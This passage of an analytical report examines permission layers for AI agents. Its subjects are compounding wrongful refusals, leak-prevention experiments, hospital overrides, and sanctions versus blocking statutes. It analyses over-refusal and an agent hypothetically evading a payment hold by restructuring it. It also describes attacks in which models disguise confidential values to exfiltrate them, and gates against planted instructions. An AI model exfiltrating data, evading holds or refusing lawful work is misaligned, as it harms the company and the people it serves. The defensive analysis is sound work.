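Some wrong refusals come from rules that are stricter than the law. In the bankruptcy experiment described earlier, most of the law students chose a strict reading because it was easier to program. Organisations also read laws too strictly. In *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, the American Medical Association (AMA) addresses the belief that HIPAA makes hospitals put an extra barrier on the health records of all their own employees, so that a colleague has to authenticate again and document a reason before opening them. The privacy rule contains no such general requirement. In a permission layer, a prohibition based on this belief would be labelled "HIPAA" and override every conflicting permit.

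Even rare errors add up when many regimes each have a veto. Suppose each regime's encoding wrongly denies a share *p* of lawful actions, *n* regimes apply, and their errors are independent. An action goes through only if all *n* let it through, so the share of lawful actions the layer blocks is:

*blocked = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With *p* = 2% and ten regimes, the layer blocks about 18% of lawful actions (1 − 0.98¹⁰), even though each regime's encoding is 98% accurate on them. An agent's task also has many steps, and one refusal may be enough to stop it. A task with 20 steps under ten regimes involves 200 checks, so even if *p* is only 0.1%, about 18% of such tasks meet at least one wrongful refusal.

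| Wrong denials per regime (*p*) | One action, ten regimes | 20-step task, ten regimes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18.3% | 98.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 86.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 18.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

If ten regimes apply, each encoding could wrongly deny only about one in 20,000 lawful actions to keep failures of 20-step tasks down to 1%. The number *n* counts only regimes that apply, so ten is high for an ordinary invoice. A good applicability test therefore reduces wrong refusals without improving any of the rules.

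Real errors are rarely independent. If all ten encodings read the same customer-country field and deny when it is blank, they deny the same actions, and the total stays at 2%. If their errors never coincide, the total is 20%, so the 18.3% for independent errors is close to the worst case. If half of each encoding's errors come from a cause that all ten share, the total is about 10.5%.

Errors also repeat from step to step, because software applies the same wrong rule every time. In the 0.1% case, suppose the 20 steps are 20 nearly identical emails. Either all of them go out or none do, so about 1% of tasks fail, not 18%. But those tasks fail on every attempt and affect the same customers each time, though the repetition also makes the faulty rule easier to find.

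Shared errors also remove the protection that overlapping prohibitions provide. Suppose three regimes prohibit the same kind of transfer, and each encoding misses it 5% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three encodings fail on one transfer in 8,000. If one wrong label in the customer database causes all the misses, they all fail on one in 20.

### Blocking the prohibited use and keeping the lawful one

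If a company judges its permission layer only by how many prohibited actions it stops, a layer that refuses everything gets full marks. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, avoid this by testing actions in pairs. Each pair has one prohibited use of some data and one authorised use that the task requires, in the same scenario. *D* is 1 if the prohibited use happens and 0 if it doesn't. *A* is 1 if the authorised use is completed and 0 if it isn't. The joint score is:

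*C = (1 − D) × A*

A system that refuses everything (*D* = 0, *A* = 0) and a system that allows everything (*D* = 1, *A* = 1) both score 0.

Their main experiment had 32 scenarios, each containing two confidential values of the same kind. The policy authorised the agents to disclose one and prohibited them from disclosing the other. Attacking models tried to get the prohibited value out by passing it off as a project name or a reference number, and could revise their attempt for up to 10 or 24 rounds. The researchers compared three defences, each tested in 1,152 runs at the 24-round limit:

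| Defence | Prohibited value withheld | Both uses handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Review by kind of data only | about 88% | 0% |
| Review that knows both values and their permissions | 97–98% | about 97% |
| The same, plus software that deletes the prohibited value | 100% | over 99% |

The first defence, which Zhang and colleagues call class-only review, never achieved both goals, although it scored fairly well on the usual measure. It failed because it couldn't tell the authorised value from the prohibited one and didn't keep the authorised value in. Object binding, which means telling the reviewer which permission belongs to which value, solved most of the problem, and the deletion step removed the remaining leaks. The full defence leaked no exact copy of a prohibited value in 2,304 runs across both round limits.

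In a separate test with only one confidential value per scenario, class-only control leaked nothing in 288 runs and completed the authorised use 99.65% of the time. A company that tested its permission layer this way would have found no problems.

A rule such as "never send health data outside the company" works like class-only review. Under deny-overrides, adding a permit for a particular file can't allow a lawful disclosure, because the prohibition overrides the permit. Any exception for that file has to be written into the prohibition as a condition.

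Another experiment shows that fewer wrong permits need not mean more wrong refusals. The researchers split a protected record among several agents' messages, so that no single message contained all of it, and another agent then proposed a prohibited use of the whole record. A layer that read each message separately let through 413 of 480 prohibited actions. A layer that read them together let through none. Both completed 459 of 480 authorised actions. The policy was the same in both cases, and the improvement came entirely from giving the check more information. (A later section covers harm that arises from several actions together.)

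Adding a check can also block authorised actions. In a test where the policy changed during the task, agents that reread the current policy completed all 120 authorised actions and took one prohibited action in 240 trials. The researchers then added a gate that also verified the policy version and the record's history. The gate stopped the one prohibited action but also refused 37 of the 120 authorised ones.

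Failing closed, which means refusing whatever the layer can't identify, has a similar drawback. When fifteen agents each held part of a record, the layer failed to identify the record in 19 of 168 cases and let the prohibited action through. Failing closed would have blocked all 19 prohibited actions, but also the 19 authorised actions paired with them.

The effect on ordinary work varied by model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gate that blocked planted instructions raised the number of tasks completed properly from 9 to 21 out of 24. In one run, it stopped the agent from forwarding a private email but left the requested lunch appointment in place. In an exploratory test with Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, a similar gate cut the number of completed tasks from 15 to 6 out of 32.

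The main scenarios were invented, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and a paraphrase of a secret didn't count as a leak. The bigger limitation for legal use is that the researchers supplied the correct permission for every value, so their 99% measures how well software can enforce a known answer, not whether a company has read the GDPR correctly.

### Exceptions that stop working

Deny-overrides disables any legal exception written as a separate permit, such as the research rule in the encoded Australian Copyright Act. The exception works only as a condition inside the prohibition, which Cedar supports with an "unless" clause. Adding an exception therefore requires editing the prohibition, which leaves open who may do so.

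When Microsoft's engine merges a company's policy with those of its teams, it discards any team rule that would override a company-wide prohibition of the same name. Microsoft's *ADR 0014* (2026), a design decision dated 10 April, explains that a team could otherwise cancel the prohibition by adding a line to its own file.

Microsoft compares the decision to deny assignments in its Azure cloud service, which are fixed in the same way, and to deny-overrides in XACML. It admits that this reduces flexibility, because a team with a legitimate need for an exception has to get the parent policy changed.

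This is mostly right for statutes, since a sales team shouldn't be able to exempt itself from sanctions law. But the people who know that an exception applies are often local. The US Treasury can license payments that its sanctions otherwise prohibit. Suppose it licenses the German subsidiary to pay the Chinese supplier in Request C for goods already delivered. The subsidiary's lawyer adds a permit, but the engine drops it, and the payment remains blocked even though US law now allows it.

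Head office can then rewrite the prohibition to exempt only this payer's payments to this supplier for these invoices. Or somebody in a hurry can take the supplier off the blocked list, which lets every company in the group pay it for anything. Requiring head office to make the exceptions may therefore make them broader than the local rule would have been.

A better arrangement is for head office to write "deny unless the licence register covers this payment" and let local lawyers maintain the register under supervision. Head office would still decide what counts as an exception, and the people who hold the licence would supply the facts.

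### Who lifts a wrong refusal

Many hospital record systems have long had an emergency override known as "break the glass", which lets users open a record the rules would otherwise block if they first read a warning and give a reason. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call this type of rule a "prescript". It makes room for human judgment before access and so discourages abuse.

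*Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) examines a Break The Glass system at São João Hospital in Porto. A Portuguese law restricts genetic information to genetics specialists, and the hospital drew up a list of authorised staff. From May 2009, anyone else who tried to open a genetic report saw a warning and had to choose a reason for opening it or give up.

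By the end of 2012, staff had made 6,175 attempts. The system at first refused 5,608 of them (91%) because the person wasn't on the list. Staff overrode 55% of these refusals and gave up after the other 45%.

The reasons users gave for overriding refusals suggest that many refusals were wrong. Users wrote their own explanation 1,008 times, and in 52% of these they said they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. One person overrode the system 131 times and always chose the reason "I belong or should belong to the authorised group". Ferreira and colleagues think the hospital may need to update its list, and that the law may not match how care works. The log can't show whether the people who gave up were curious colleagues or doctors who went without information they needed.

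The override got people past the refusal, but an override that staff use thousands of times no longer singles out unusual cases for review. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) found the same problem in another hospital's logs, where staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users authorised themselves to open patient records, and opened about half of 100,000 records this way.

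Overrides on hospital medicine cabinets show how the habit can form. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes nurses using overrides to skip the pharmacist's check in cases that weren't urgent. The suggested causes include unclear rules about when an override is allowed, too little training, and queues at the cabinet.

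When a system has no official override, people work around it. Hassidim, Korach and colleagues, in *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, asked medical staff whether a colleague had ever given them a login. Of 299 respondents, 220 (73.6%) said yes, including all 45 residents. Among interns, 69% said one reason was that their own permissions didn't let them do their job, compared with 24% of everyone else. About 2,500 people saw the survey, and those who had shared logins may have been more likely to respond.

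Other evidence supports this. In *The role of undergraduate medical students training in respect for patient confidentiality*, 59.2% of the students surveyed had opened patient records with a professional's login. Interviews can miss login sharing. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most of the hospital staff interviewed denied sharing logins, but five members of the support team knew that it happened.

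These workarounds weaken the premise that a wrong permit does more harm than a wrong refusal, because a wrong refusal can lead people to take the same action without supervision. If the layer refuses to let the agent send a contract to Vienna, an employee will probably email it instead. The company then has no check on the action, and its log records only the refusal. Hassidim and colleagues recommend letting every user take a single action with full privileges, with an automatic notice to a senior colleague. That would at least keep the action in the log.

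The person who changes the rule can also make things worse. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) finds that administrators often fix a refusal by trial and error and end up granting too much access. Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, put the share of such fixes in that study at 38.1%. The 2017 study took its cases from online forums and mailing lists, where people tend to bring problems they couldn't solve, so the share in ordinary work may be lower.

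A major cause is that the software often doesn't record why it denied access. In five widely used server programs, Shen and colleagues found that between 14% and 65% of the places in the code that deny access wrote no message to the log by default. Many of the existing messages left out who had been refused, what they were trying to do, or to what. The researchers built a tool that adds this information and tested it by giving 32 administrators six real problems. The administrators made 27 fixes that granted too much access when they had the original messages, but only one when they had the improved messages, which also helped them find the cause in 64.2% less time on average. A permission layer that reports only "denied" is likely to lead to the same mistakes.

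Escalating doubtful requests instead of denying them avoids some wrong refusals. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) describes a layer that approves, escalates or denies each request according to a risk score. In tests, it denied no requests wrongly, even at its strictest setting. After three denials, the layer added 15 points to an agent's risk scores but still approved harmless calls such as a weather query. The absence of false denials is partly due to how the tests count them, since a lawful request that waits for a person's approval doesn't count as one.

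Escalation moves the burden to reviewers. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 lawful calls a day under ten regimes, each of which independently and wrongly objects to 2% of them. About 1,830 calls then need review. At three minutes each, that is more than eleven people can review in a full working day. If the error rate is 0.1%, one person can review the roughly 100 flagged calls in five hours. So escalation can correct occasional errors, but it can't make up for badly encoded rules.

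The law also limits which prohibitions a reviewer may lift. A hospital can let a doctor break its own access rule in an emergency, but no employee of the German subsidiary can waive US sanctions. In Request C, the reviewer may release the payment only after concluding that the prohibition doesn't apply, for instance because a licence covers the invoice or the software has wrongly matched the supplier to another company of the same name. The reviewer needs legal authority and enough information to check, and a manager who can press "approve" may lack both.

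### Does the strictest country then govern everyone?

Another objection is political. If any prohibition wins, the country that prohibits the most may end up deciding what a company does everywhere.

Andrew Ferguson, as chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), raised a version of this objection in letters to technology companies in August 2025. He worried that they would simplify compliance by applying the same policies in every jurisdiction, and so restrict Americans' speech or privacy even where foreign law didn't require it. He wrote that foreign governments might be counting on companies' incentive to do this. The FTC named the EU's Digital Services Act and two British laws, one on online safety and one that can require companies to weaken encryption. Ferguson's description of such laws as censorship is contested, but companies have the incentive he describes either way.

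The best reply is that deny-overrides lets a company apply each law only within its scope. If an EU rule doesn't cover a message between two people in Ohio, the EU regime returns "not applicable" and can't block it. Strict rules end up applying worldwide when a company leaves out this applicability test, often because a single global policy takes less work to maintain. A company can also split some actions by jurisdiction, for example by sending one version of a document to Munich and another to Ohio.

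Companies are usually free to be stricter than the law. In most places, a firm can give all its customers the GDPR's right to erasure without breaking any law. But the FTC's letters put some uniform policies in doubt. According to law firm Skadden's analysis, *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (2025), the FTC suggested that applying foreign censorship standards to Americans could itself be an unfair practice, particularly if no law requires it. Failing to disclose why the company applied those standards could also deceive consumers. A company that receives such a letter can no longer assume that the strictest policy is the safest, even though the letter isn't a court ruling.

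The scope reply doesn't help when two countries' laws both cover an action that the company can't divide, such as a single payment. In that case, deny-overrides does let whichever government prohibits the action decide the outcome. If the other government expressly permits the action to protect a freedom, its permission has no effect, however strong that government's connection to the case. Unlike deny-overrides, Currie's method would at least have a judge consider which state had an interest in the outcome.

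## When refusing is itself unlawful

Some governments have responded to foreign sanctions with blocking statutes, which forbid companies to obey the sanctions. A company can break such a statute by declining to pay an invoice, so its permission layer can't always treat refusal as safe.

A blocking statute forbids refusing to trade for one reason, which is to comply with the foreign law it targets. It seldom orders anyone to trade. A German company may break the law if it stops buying from a Chinese supplier because the supplier is on an American sanctions list, but not if it stops because the parts keep breaking.

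### China's two sets of blocking rules

China has two sets of blocking rules under different ministries. The Ministry of Commerce issued its Blocking Measures in January 2021. The State Council, China's cabinet, added Decree No. 835 on 13 April 2026, effective immediately, according to the law firm Reed Smith. *China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, gives 7 April as the date of Decree No. 834, a regulation on supply chains.

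Under Decree 835, the Ministry of Justice leads efforts to identify foreign measures that improperly claim authority over conduct elsewhere. It considers whether a measure violates international law, whether the foreign country has a real connection to the conduct, whether the measure harms China or Chinese companies, and "other factors". Once the ministry has identified a measure, no organisation or individual may carry it out or help to do so. Debevoise infers from this wording that the ban reaches foreign companies too. The authorities "may" announce an identification, which suggests they don't have to. A company could therefore be subject to an unpublished ban, which its permission layer could not include.

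Officials can summon a company and tell it to correct its conduct, or send it a prohibition order by name. Breaching that order can bring fines, exclusion from government contracts, and restrictions on trade, data transfers and travel. The authorities can also put a foreign company on a Malicious Entity List, which can mean frozen assets, refused visas and a ban on business with anyone in China. They can extend these measures to companies it controls, so listing the US parent could also hurt its German subsidiary. The decree creates no new crimes, but a Chinese company that suffers a loss can sue.

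The real order most like Request C was issued under the older rules, the Blocking Measures. On 2 May 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce prohibited recognising, enforcing or complying with US sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners. The US had put the refiners on its Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list for allegedly dealing in Iranian oil, and US persons must freeze the assets of anyone on that list. The order was the first use of the Blocking Measures in more than five years, according to CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026), a Chinese compliance guide.

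According to CTILS, the 2021 measures still govern when a foreign law restricts trade between Chinese companies and third countries, and Decree 835 covers other situations.

| | Blocking Measures (2021) | Decree 835 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry in charge | Commerce | Justice |
| Who must not comply with the foreign measure | Chinese citizens and organisations, under the May order | Any organisation or individual |
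| Who can apply for an exemption | Chinese citizens and organisations | Chinese citizens and organisations in a "special situation" |
| Time limit for deciding | 30 days after accepting the application | None known |
| Who can sue | Chinese citizens and organisations that the compliance harmed | The same |

American sanctions that stop a German company from paying a Chinese supplier restrict trade with a third country, so the 2021 measures probably govern Request C. Under those measures, the ministry can warn a company that disobeys, set it a deadline and fine it. Reed Smith describes the May order as addressed to Chinese persons and organisations, which would exclude the German subsidiary. The supplier might still sue, because the 2021 measures allow claims against "a party" that complied with the foreign law, and that phrase isn't limited to Chinese parties.

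Under Decree 835, the ban would bind the German subsidiary, but it could not ask for a waiver because only Chinese applicants can. Debevoise counts the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies as Chinese applicants, so a sister company in Shanghai could apply.

A lawyer has to decide which legal instrument an order is based on and whom it covers, and the company can then store the answer in the applicability test. We assume from here on that the lawyers have decided the order in Request C binds the German subsidiary.

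Few companies have faced this situation so far. China has published one blocking order, covering five refiners, and Debevoise notes that China has used its earlier countermeasures relatively rarely. More companies may face it because a US law of 18 September 2026 strengthened sanctions on Russia and extended those on Iran, and China's commerce ministry objected to the law (Zhang, 2026, *China opposes 'secondary sanctions,' urges US to maintain stable trade ties*).

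### The EU Blocking Statute

The EU's blocking statute, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), forbids EU companies to comply with the American measures on Cuba and Iran listed in its annex. Article 5 covers compliance "actively or by deliberate omission", whether directly or through a subsidiary. A company whose interests those measures affect has 30 days to inform the European Commission.

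Whether this statute matters in Request C depends on why the US sanctioned the supplier. The five refiners were accused of dealing in Iranian oil. On 5 November 2026 the US sanctioned two more Chinese companies on Cuba-related grounds, reportedly for the first time, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese firms* (2026). A German customer of one of these companies might have to deal with US law and both blocking statutes. A lawyer would first have to trace the sanctions to a law in the annex, which can be difficult because the US often imposes sanctions by executive order.

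Article 5 also allows exemptions. The Commission, working with a committee of member states, can authorise a company to comply with the foreign law if not complying "would seriously damage" the company's interests or the EU's, as quoted by EU Monitor. Lupicinio's *JUDGMENT OF THE COURT of JUSTICE ON CASE C-124/20, Bank Melli Iran* reports a Hamburg court's view that the authorities grant such exemptions restrictively and that a risk of economic loss alone isn't enough.

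The Hamburg court was hearing the leading case on the statute. Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, had a branch in the city and bought phone and internet services from Telekom Deutschland. In November 2018, shortly after the US restored sanctions on the bank, Telekom cancelled the contracts with immediate effect and gave no reason. It had no authorisation from the Commission, and its corporate group earned about half its turnover in the United States. According to the lawyers Polieri and Nazar, the first court made Telekom keep the services running until the ordinary notice period ended. Bank Melli appealed, and the Hamburg court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether Telekom could cancel even with proper notice.

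The Court answered in December 2021. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021) makes three points that matter for software:

- The ban applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything. A company that complies in advance, to be safe, is still complying.
- A company may end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was complying with a listed law, the company has to prove that it had another reason.
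- A national court can annul the cancellation, unless this would cause the company disproportionate economic loss. Whether the company applied for authorisation counts in that assessment.

In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), Advocate General Gerard Hogan advised the Court to adopt a stricter rule than it did, under which a cancellation would be invalid unless the company could justify it on grounds other than the sanctions. The Court held that a company did not have to give reasons until the evidence suggested that it had cancelled because of the sanctions. This compromise is sensible because a customer can rarely prove why its supplier cancelled, but it gives a lot of weight to the company's own written records.

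The statute has had limited effect. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief by a Palestinian human-rights organisation, finds that there has been little enforcement and that member states apply the law differently. A company may therefore worry more about the US penalty than the European one, which may explain why it refuses but doesn't make the refusal lawful.

### The International Criminal Court dispute

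A refusal that was lawful one day can become unlawful the next if the EU adds a law to its annex. A current dispute over the International Criminal Court (ICC), the war-crimes tribunal in The Hague, could have this effect.

On 9 October 2026 the US put the International Criminal Court itself on the SDN list under Executive Order 14203, according to the compliance blog Mr. Sanctions (*October 9, 2026*, 2026). The US objects to the court's jurisdiction over citizens of countries that never joined it, including American soldiers serving in countries that did (EJIL: Talk!, *The US Sanctions Against the ICC*, 2026). It also issued four general licences, which are standing permissions for certain dealings with the court, on subjects including telecommunications and business software, pensions, and detainees (Mr. Sanctions, 2026). The sanctions are due to take effect on 7 April 2027 (van den Berg,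 *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, 2026).

Executive Order 14203 isn't listed in the annex to the EU blocking statute, so a European supplier that stops serving the International Criminal Court because of the order doesn't breach the statute. Many people want it added. Duval (2026), in *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump*, points out that the Commission can add the US sanctions by a delegated act, which doesn't need a positive vote from the Council or the Parliament. He expects the statute to work better here than it did for Iran, because a caterer or an electricity company in The Hague has much less to lose in the United States than a bank. That is plausible for caterers, but the court also needs banks, insurers and technology companies. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President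 Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) names all three among the firms at risk of American retaliation and asks for the statute to be activated immediately.

The chairs of five European Parliament bodies made the same request (The Brussels Times, *European Parliament condemns US sanctions on International Criminal Court*, 2026). The Commission said on 19 October that it had no date for a decision. On 9 November Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign-policy chief, called the statute a last resort (EconoTimes, *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating*, 2026). The court's member states have chosen to negotiate. On 7 December they agreed to set up a contact group of up to eleven countries but didn't adopt the limits on the court's powers that the US had demanded (van den Berg, *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*, 2026).

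Suppose a European software company provides the court's email, and an AI agent manages the company's customer accounts. What the company may do depends on when the US sanctions start and when, if ever, the annex changes.

| | Executive order not in the EU annex | Executive order in the EU annex |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7 April 2027 | It can keep serving the court or stop | It can keep serving the court, but can't stop because of the sanctions |
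| From 7 April 2027 | It can stop, and risks US penalties if it continues without a licence | It can't lawfully stop because of the sanctions, and risks US penalties if it continues without a licence |

Under the common rule "refuse any customer on the SDN list", the agent would have cut off the court's email on 9 October, six months before the sanctions were due to take effect. If the Commission changes the annex, the same rule will put the company in breach of EU law. The list doesn't include the date the sanctions take effect or the date of any change to the annex, so someone has to enter both, along with the terms of each licence.

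### How the log can prove the reason

The earlier definition of a conflict asked whether any available course of action satisfies both regimes. For a blocking statute, each course of action has to include the reason for it:

*US law accepts:* refusing, for any reason

*Chinese law accepts:* paying, or refusing for a reason other than the sanctions

Both laws allow the subsidiary to refuse payment for another reason. If the machine parts had arrived broken, it could withhold payment and comply with both laws. In Request C, the parts have arrived and nobody disputes the invoice, so the subsidiary has no such reason and can't lawfully invent one.

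A policy engine records why it blocked a payment, whereas outsiders have to guess why a manager refused to pay. A log entry such as "deny: supplier on SDN list" is strong evidence that the company was complying with the sanctions. Under the *Bank Melli* ruling, this could be enough to make the company prove that it had another reason. Outsiders may also be able to obtain the log. China's Ministry of Justice can inspect premises and collect documents when it investigates a foreign measure, according to Debevoise, and a US court can order discovery.

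The same log entry can support the company's defence in the US and count as an admission in China. But the company can't just stop keeping the record, because US rules require it to keep records of transactions subject to US sanctions for ten years.

A log can also record the wrong reason for a refusal. If a deny-overrides engine checks the sanctions rule first and stops there, the log will contain only that rule, even if the payment would also have failed because nobody had approved the purchase order. A company that may have to explain its refusals should therefore evaluate every rule and record every match.

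It can also rerun the request with the sanctions rule switched off. If the engine still refuses the payment, there was an independent ground for refusing. If it allows the payment, the sanctions rule alone caused the refusal. This is a better test than a manager's memory of a decision from two years ago, but it doesn't rule out a pretext. If the company wrote the other rule behind the refusal a week after the supplier was listed, a judge will want to know why. A pattern of similar conduct can also count as evidence. Telekom, for example, had sent similar notices to at least four other companies with links to Iran.

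The law firm Debevoise advises companies in China to revise contract clauses that mention foreign sanctions as a ground for termination. Revising a contract is ordinary legal work, but removing a rule's name from a log to hide why the software acted could be evidence tampering.

The company can legitimately limit who sees the reason for a denial. An agent that gets the error "denied by US sanctions rule" may repeat it in an email to the supplier. The gateway should send the agent a neutral message, such as "held for review", and keep the full explanation in a log for the legal department. This is compatible with Shen and colleagues' finding that detailed denial messages prevent mistakes, because the people who fix the rule can still read the full explanation.

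### Request C under each response

If the agent pays and the supplier is on the SDN list, the American bank that handles the dollar payment has to freeze the money. The subsidiary may owe a penalty for involving the bank, and civil liability under US sanctions law doesn't depend on intent. The supplier still doesn't have the money and may sue. Paying may therefore break US law without satisfying the Chinese side.

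If the agent refuses, as any engine that uses deny-overrides will, the subsidiary complies with US law but violates the Chinese order, which forbids refusing because of the sanctions. The supplier can sue for its losses in a Chinese court, and it may also have a claim in Germany if the sanctions come from a law in the EU annex. The company may not notice the problem until the claim arrives, because the log shows an ordinary denial.

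*The agent delays.* If the invoice isn't due for another 30 days, waiting does no harm. After the due date, waiting is a form of not paying, and the EU statute expressly covers deliberate omissions. An escalation that nobody answers therefore becomes a refusal. The official procedures can take longer than the time allowed for payment. China's commerce ministry has 30 days to decide on an exemption once it accepts the application, and the US Treasury has no fixed deadline for a licence. The layer should therefore check the supplier when the invoice arrives, not when the agent tries to pay it.

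If the agent tells a supplier "US sanctions prevent us from paying you", the supplier can use the message as evidence. The message may also break German law, which forbids companies to declare in foreign trade that they are joining a boycott of another country, although it is debatable whether this covers a refusal to pay one company. "A technical problem has delayed your payment" is a lie, and a court that discovers it will be less inclined to believe the company's other explanations. "We are reviewing your invoice" is safe if somebody is reviewing it.

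None of these responses solves the problem, but they differ in what the company can still change afterward. The best automatic response is to hold the payment until shortly before the due date, because the company can still choose any of the other responses. When the hold ends, somebody has to choose which law to risk breaking, unless one of the exceptions applies.

### Licences, exemptions and other ways out

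The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers the sanctions, issues two kinds of licence. Anyone who meets the terms of a general licence is covered without applying. A specific licence covers one applicant's transaction, and the subsidiary, its parent or the bank could apply for one.

A general licence may allow a payment only on certain terms. OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026) gave people until 17 September to wind down their dealings with several persons whom the US had sanctioned on 18 August over the ICC. Any payment to them had to go into a blocked account, where they couldn't use it. A similar licence in Request C would let the subsidiary pay without breaching US law, but the supplier still couldn't use the money, and the Chinese authorities might well regard this as compliance with the sanctions. The Treasury can also withdraw a licence quickly.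 In 2026 it gave Iran's oil sector some relief and soon reversed it, as Alpert discusses in *Expert Q&A* (2026). The layer therefore has to check a licence on the day of payment, even if a lawyer confirmed it when the invoice arrived.

The Chinese and European exemptions instead allow a company to comply with the sanctions. The German subsidiary can apply to the European Commission if the EU statute covers the case. It probably can't apply in China, because both Chinese routes are for Chinese citizens and organisations.

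A company that has already broken US law can try the foreign-compulsion defence. American courts developed it mainly in antitrust cases, for defendants whom a foreign government had forced to do what US law prohibits. In 1970, a court in Delaware accepted it from oil companies that had refused to supply a competitor because the Venezuelan government forbade the sales. The foreign government must have required the conduct, not just permitted it. *Hartford* is similar, because the reinsurers there could have obeyed both laws.

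Blocking statutes are a weak basis for this defence. They forbid a company to refuse trade for one reason but don't require it to trade, so a prosecutor can reply that nobody forced the company to pay. In *United States v. Brodie* (2001), a federal court in Pennsylvania rejected the defence for sales to Cuba, even though Canadian, British and European laws forbade compliance with the American embargo. The argument would be stronger in Request C if a Chinese court had ordered the subsidiary to pay this invoice. Even then, a judge would rule on the defence only after the payment, so a permission layer shouldn't treat the defence as a reason to allow it.

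The company may also be able to restructure the transaction as a euro payment through European banks. The parent's American staff can't approve or arrange it, because that would involve US persons.

US sanctions may also apply because of where the software runs. In 2020 SITA, a Swiss-based technology company for airlines, paid about $7.8 million to settle US claims over services to sanctioned airlines. The case rested partly on the services' use of American software and of servers in the United States. An agent whose model or gateway runs on American servers could create a similar link, even if the payment stays in Europe. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI agents, so a lawyer should check where the software runs before the company relies on a euro payment.

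| Way out | Who can use it | Who decides | What the agent can prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| US general licence | Anyone who meets its terms | The company's lawyers, at their own risk | A comparison of the invoice with the terms and expiry date |
| US specific licence | Anyone with an interest in the transaction | OFAC | A draft application with the contract, invoice and delivery records |
| Chinese exemption | Chinese citizens and organisations | The Ministry of Commerce or of Justice | A draft for a Chinese group company, with the facts, reasons and scope |
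| EU authorisation | EU companies, for laws in the annex | The European Commission | Figures on the damage that not complying would cause |
| Foreign compulsion | A defendant in a US case | A US judge | A chronology of orders, threats and deadlines |
| Restructuring | The company | Its lawyers and managers | A list of the banks, staff and servers that would take part |

The agent can do much of this work faster than a person, since most of it is finding documents and copying facts into forms. But it shouldn't submit any of the applications, because each one commits the company to an account of its own motives. An application to OFAC also discloses the transaction to the US government, and asking the Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions makes it hard to argue later that they had nothing to do with the refusal.

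The agent also mustn't restructure the payment on its own initiative. A model that receives "held for review" may retry the payment in euros, through another bank or in smaller amounts. If the purpose is to get around the sanctions, US law can treat this as evasion, a separate offence. The layer should therefore hold every payment towards that invoice while the case is open, in any currency and from any account in the group.

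## Rules for deciding which regime prevails

When two laws in the same legal system conflict and no exception removes the conflict, priority rules often determine which law to follow. Once lawyers have identified the right priority rule, a permission layer can apply it to every request instead of automatically following the law that prohibits the action.

### The three maxims

Relac (2025), in *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?*, describes three traditional priority rules, which lawyers know by their Latin names:

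- *Higher law* (lex superior): a rule from a higher source prevails over one from a lower source, as a constitution does over a statute.
- *More specific law* (lex specialis): a rule for a special case prevails over a general one.
- *Later law* (lex posterior): a newer rule prevails over an older one.

The rule that a more specific law prevails over a general one can conflict with the rule that a later law prevails over an earlier one. Suppose a 2012 statute requires banks to keep copies of customers' passports for ten years, and a 2022 statute from the same parliament requires all companies to delete such copies after five. A bank with a six-year-old copy must keep it if the more specific law prevails, but delete it if the later law does. If the five-year limit came from an EU regulation, the bank would have to delete the copy, because EU law takes precedence over national law.

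Lawyers agree that higher law takes priority, but they disagree about which rule to apply next. Prakken (1993), in *A logical framework for modelling legal argument*, reports that most legal scholars rank later law second, while some prefer the more specific law. The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), a United Nations study group report, concludes that the choice between later and more specific law "should be decided contextually". It also lists general rules that a specific rule can't displace, including the most basic norms of international law. A company therefore can't rely on software alone to resolve conflicts by applying these three priority rules in a fixed order.

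It may be unclear which rule is more specific. A rule about invoices and a rule about health data both cover a hospital bill, but neither is a special case of the other. Zorzetto (2012), in *The Lex Specialis Principle and its Uses in Legal Argumentation*, finds marked disagreement among lawyers and judges about which rules count as special. She also points out that a specific rule may add detail to a general one without replacing it. If a general law requires companies to protect personal data and a specific law requires hospitals to encrypt it, a hospital has to obey both. An engine that uses "most specific wins" would drop the general duty for no legal reason.

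Legislatures sometimes write priority rules for particular subjects, and these can conflict too. Prakken gives an example from the Dutch civil code of the time. Under section 1624, the rules on leasing business premises prevailed over the rules for any other type of contract. Section 1637c gave the same precedence to the rules on employment. If a contract combined a job with the lease of a shop, each section gave priority to its own rules. Both sections were also rules about contracts, so each applied to the conflict between them, a problem Prakken leaves open.

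His method for combining the maxims usefully distinguishes *equal* rules from *incomparable* ones. If two rules have equal rank, the software goes on to the next maxim and checks which is later or more specific. If their ranks are incomparable, it stops and neither rule wins. A German statute and an American one are incomparable, so it doesn't matter which is newer. An engine with numeric priorities can't represent incomparable ranks. In Microsoft's draft, a German and an American prohibition have equal rank by default.

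### What a ranking can settle

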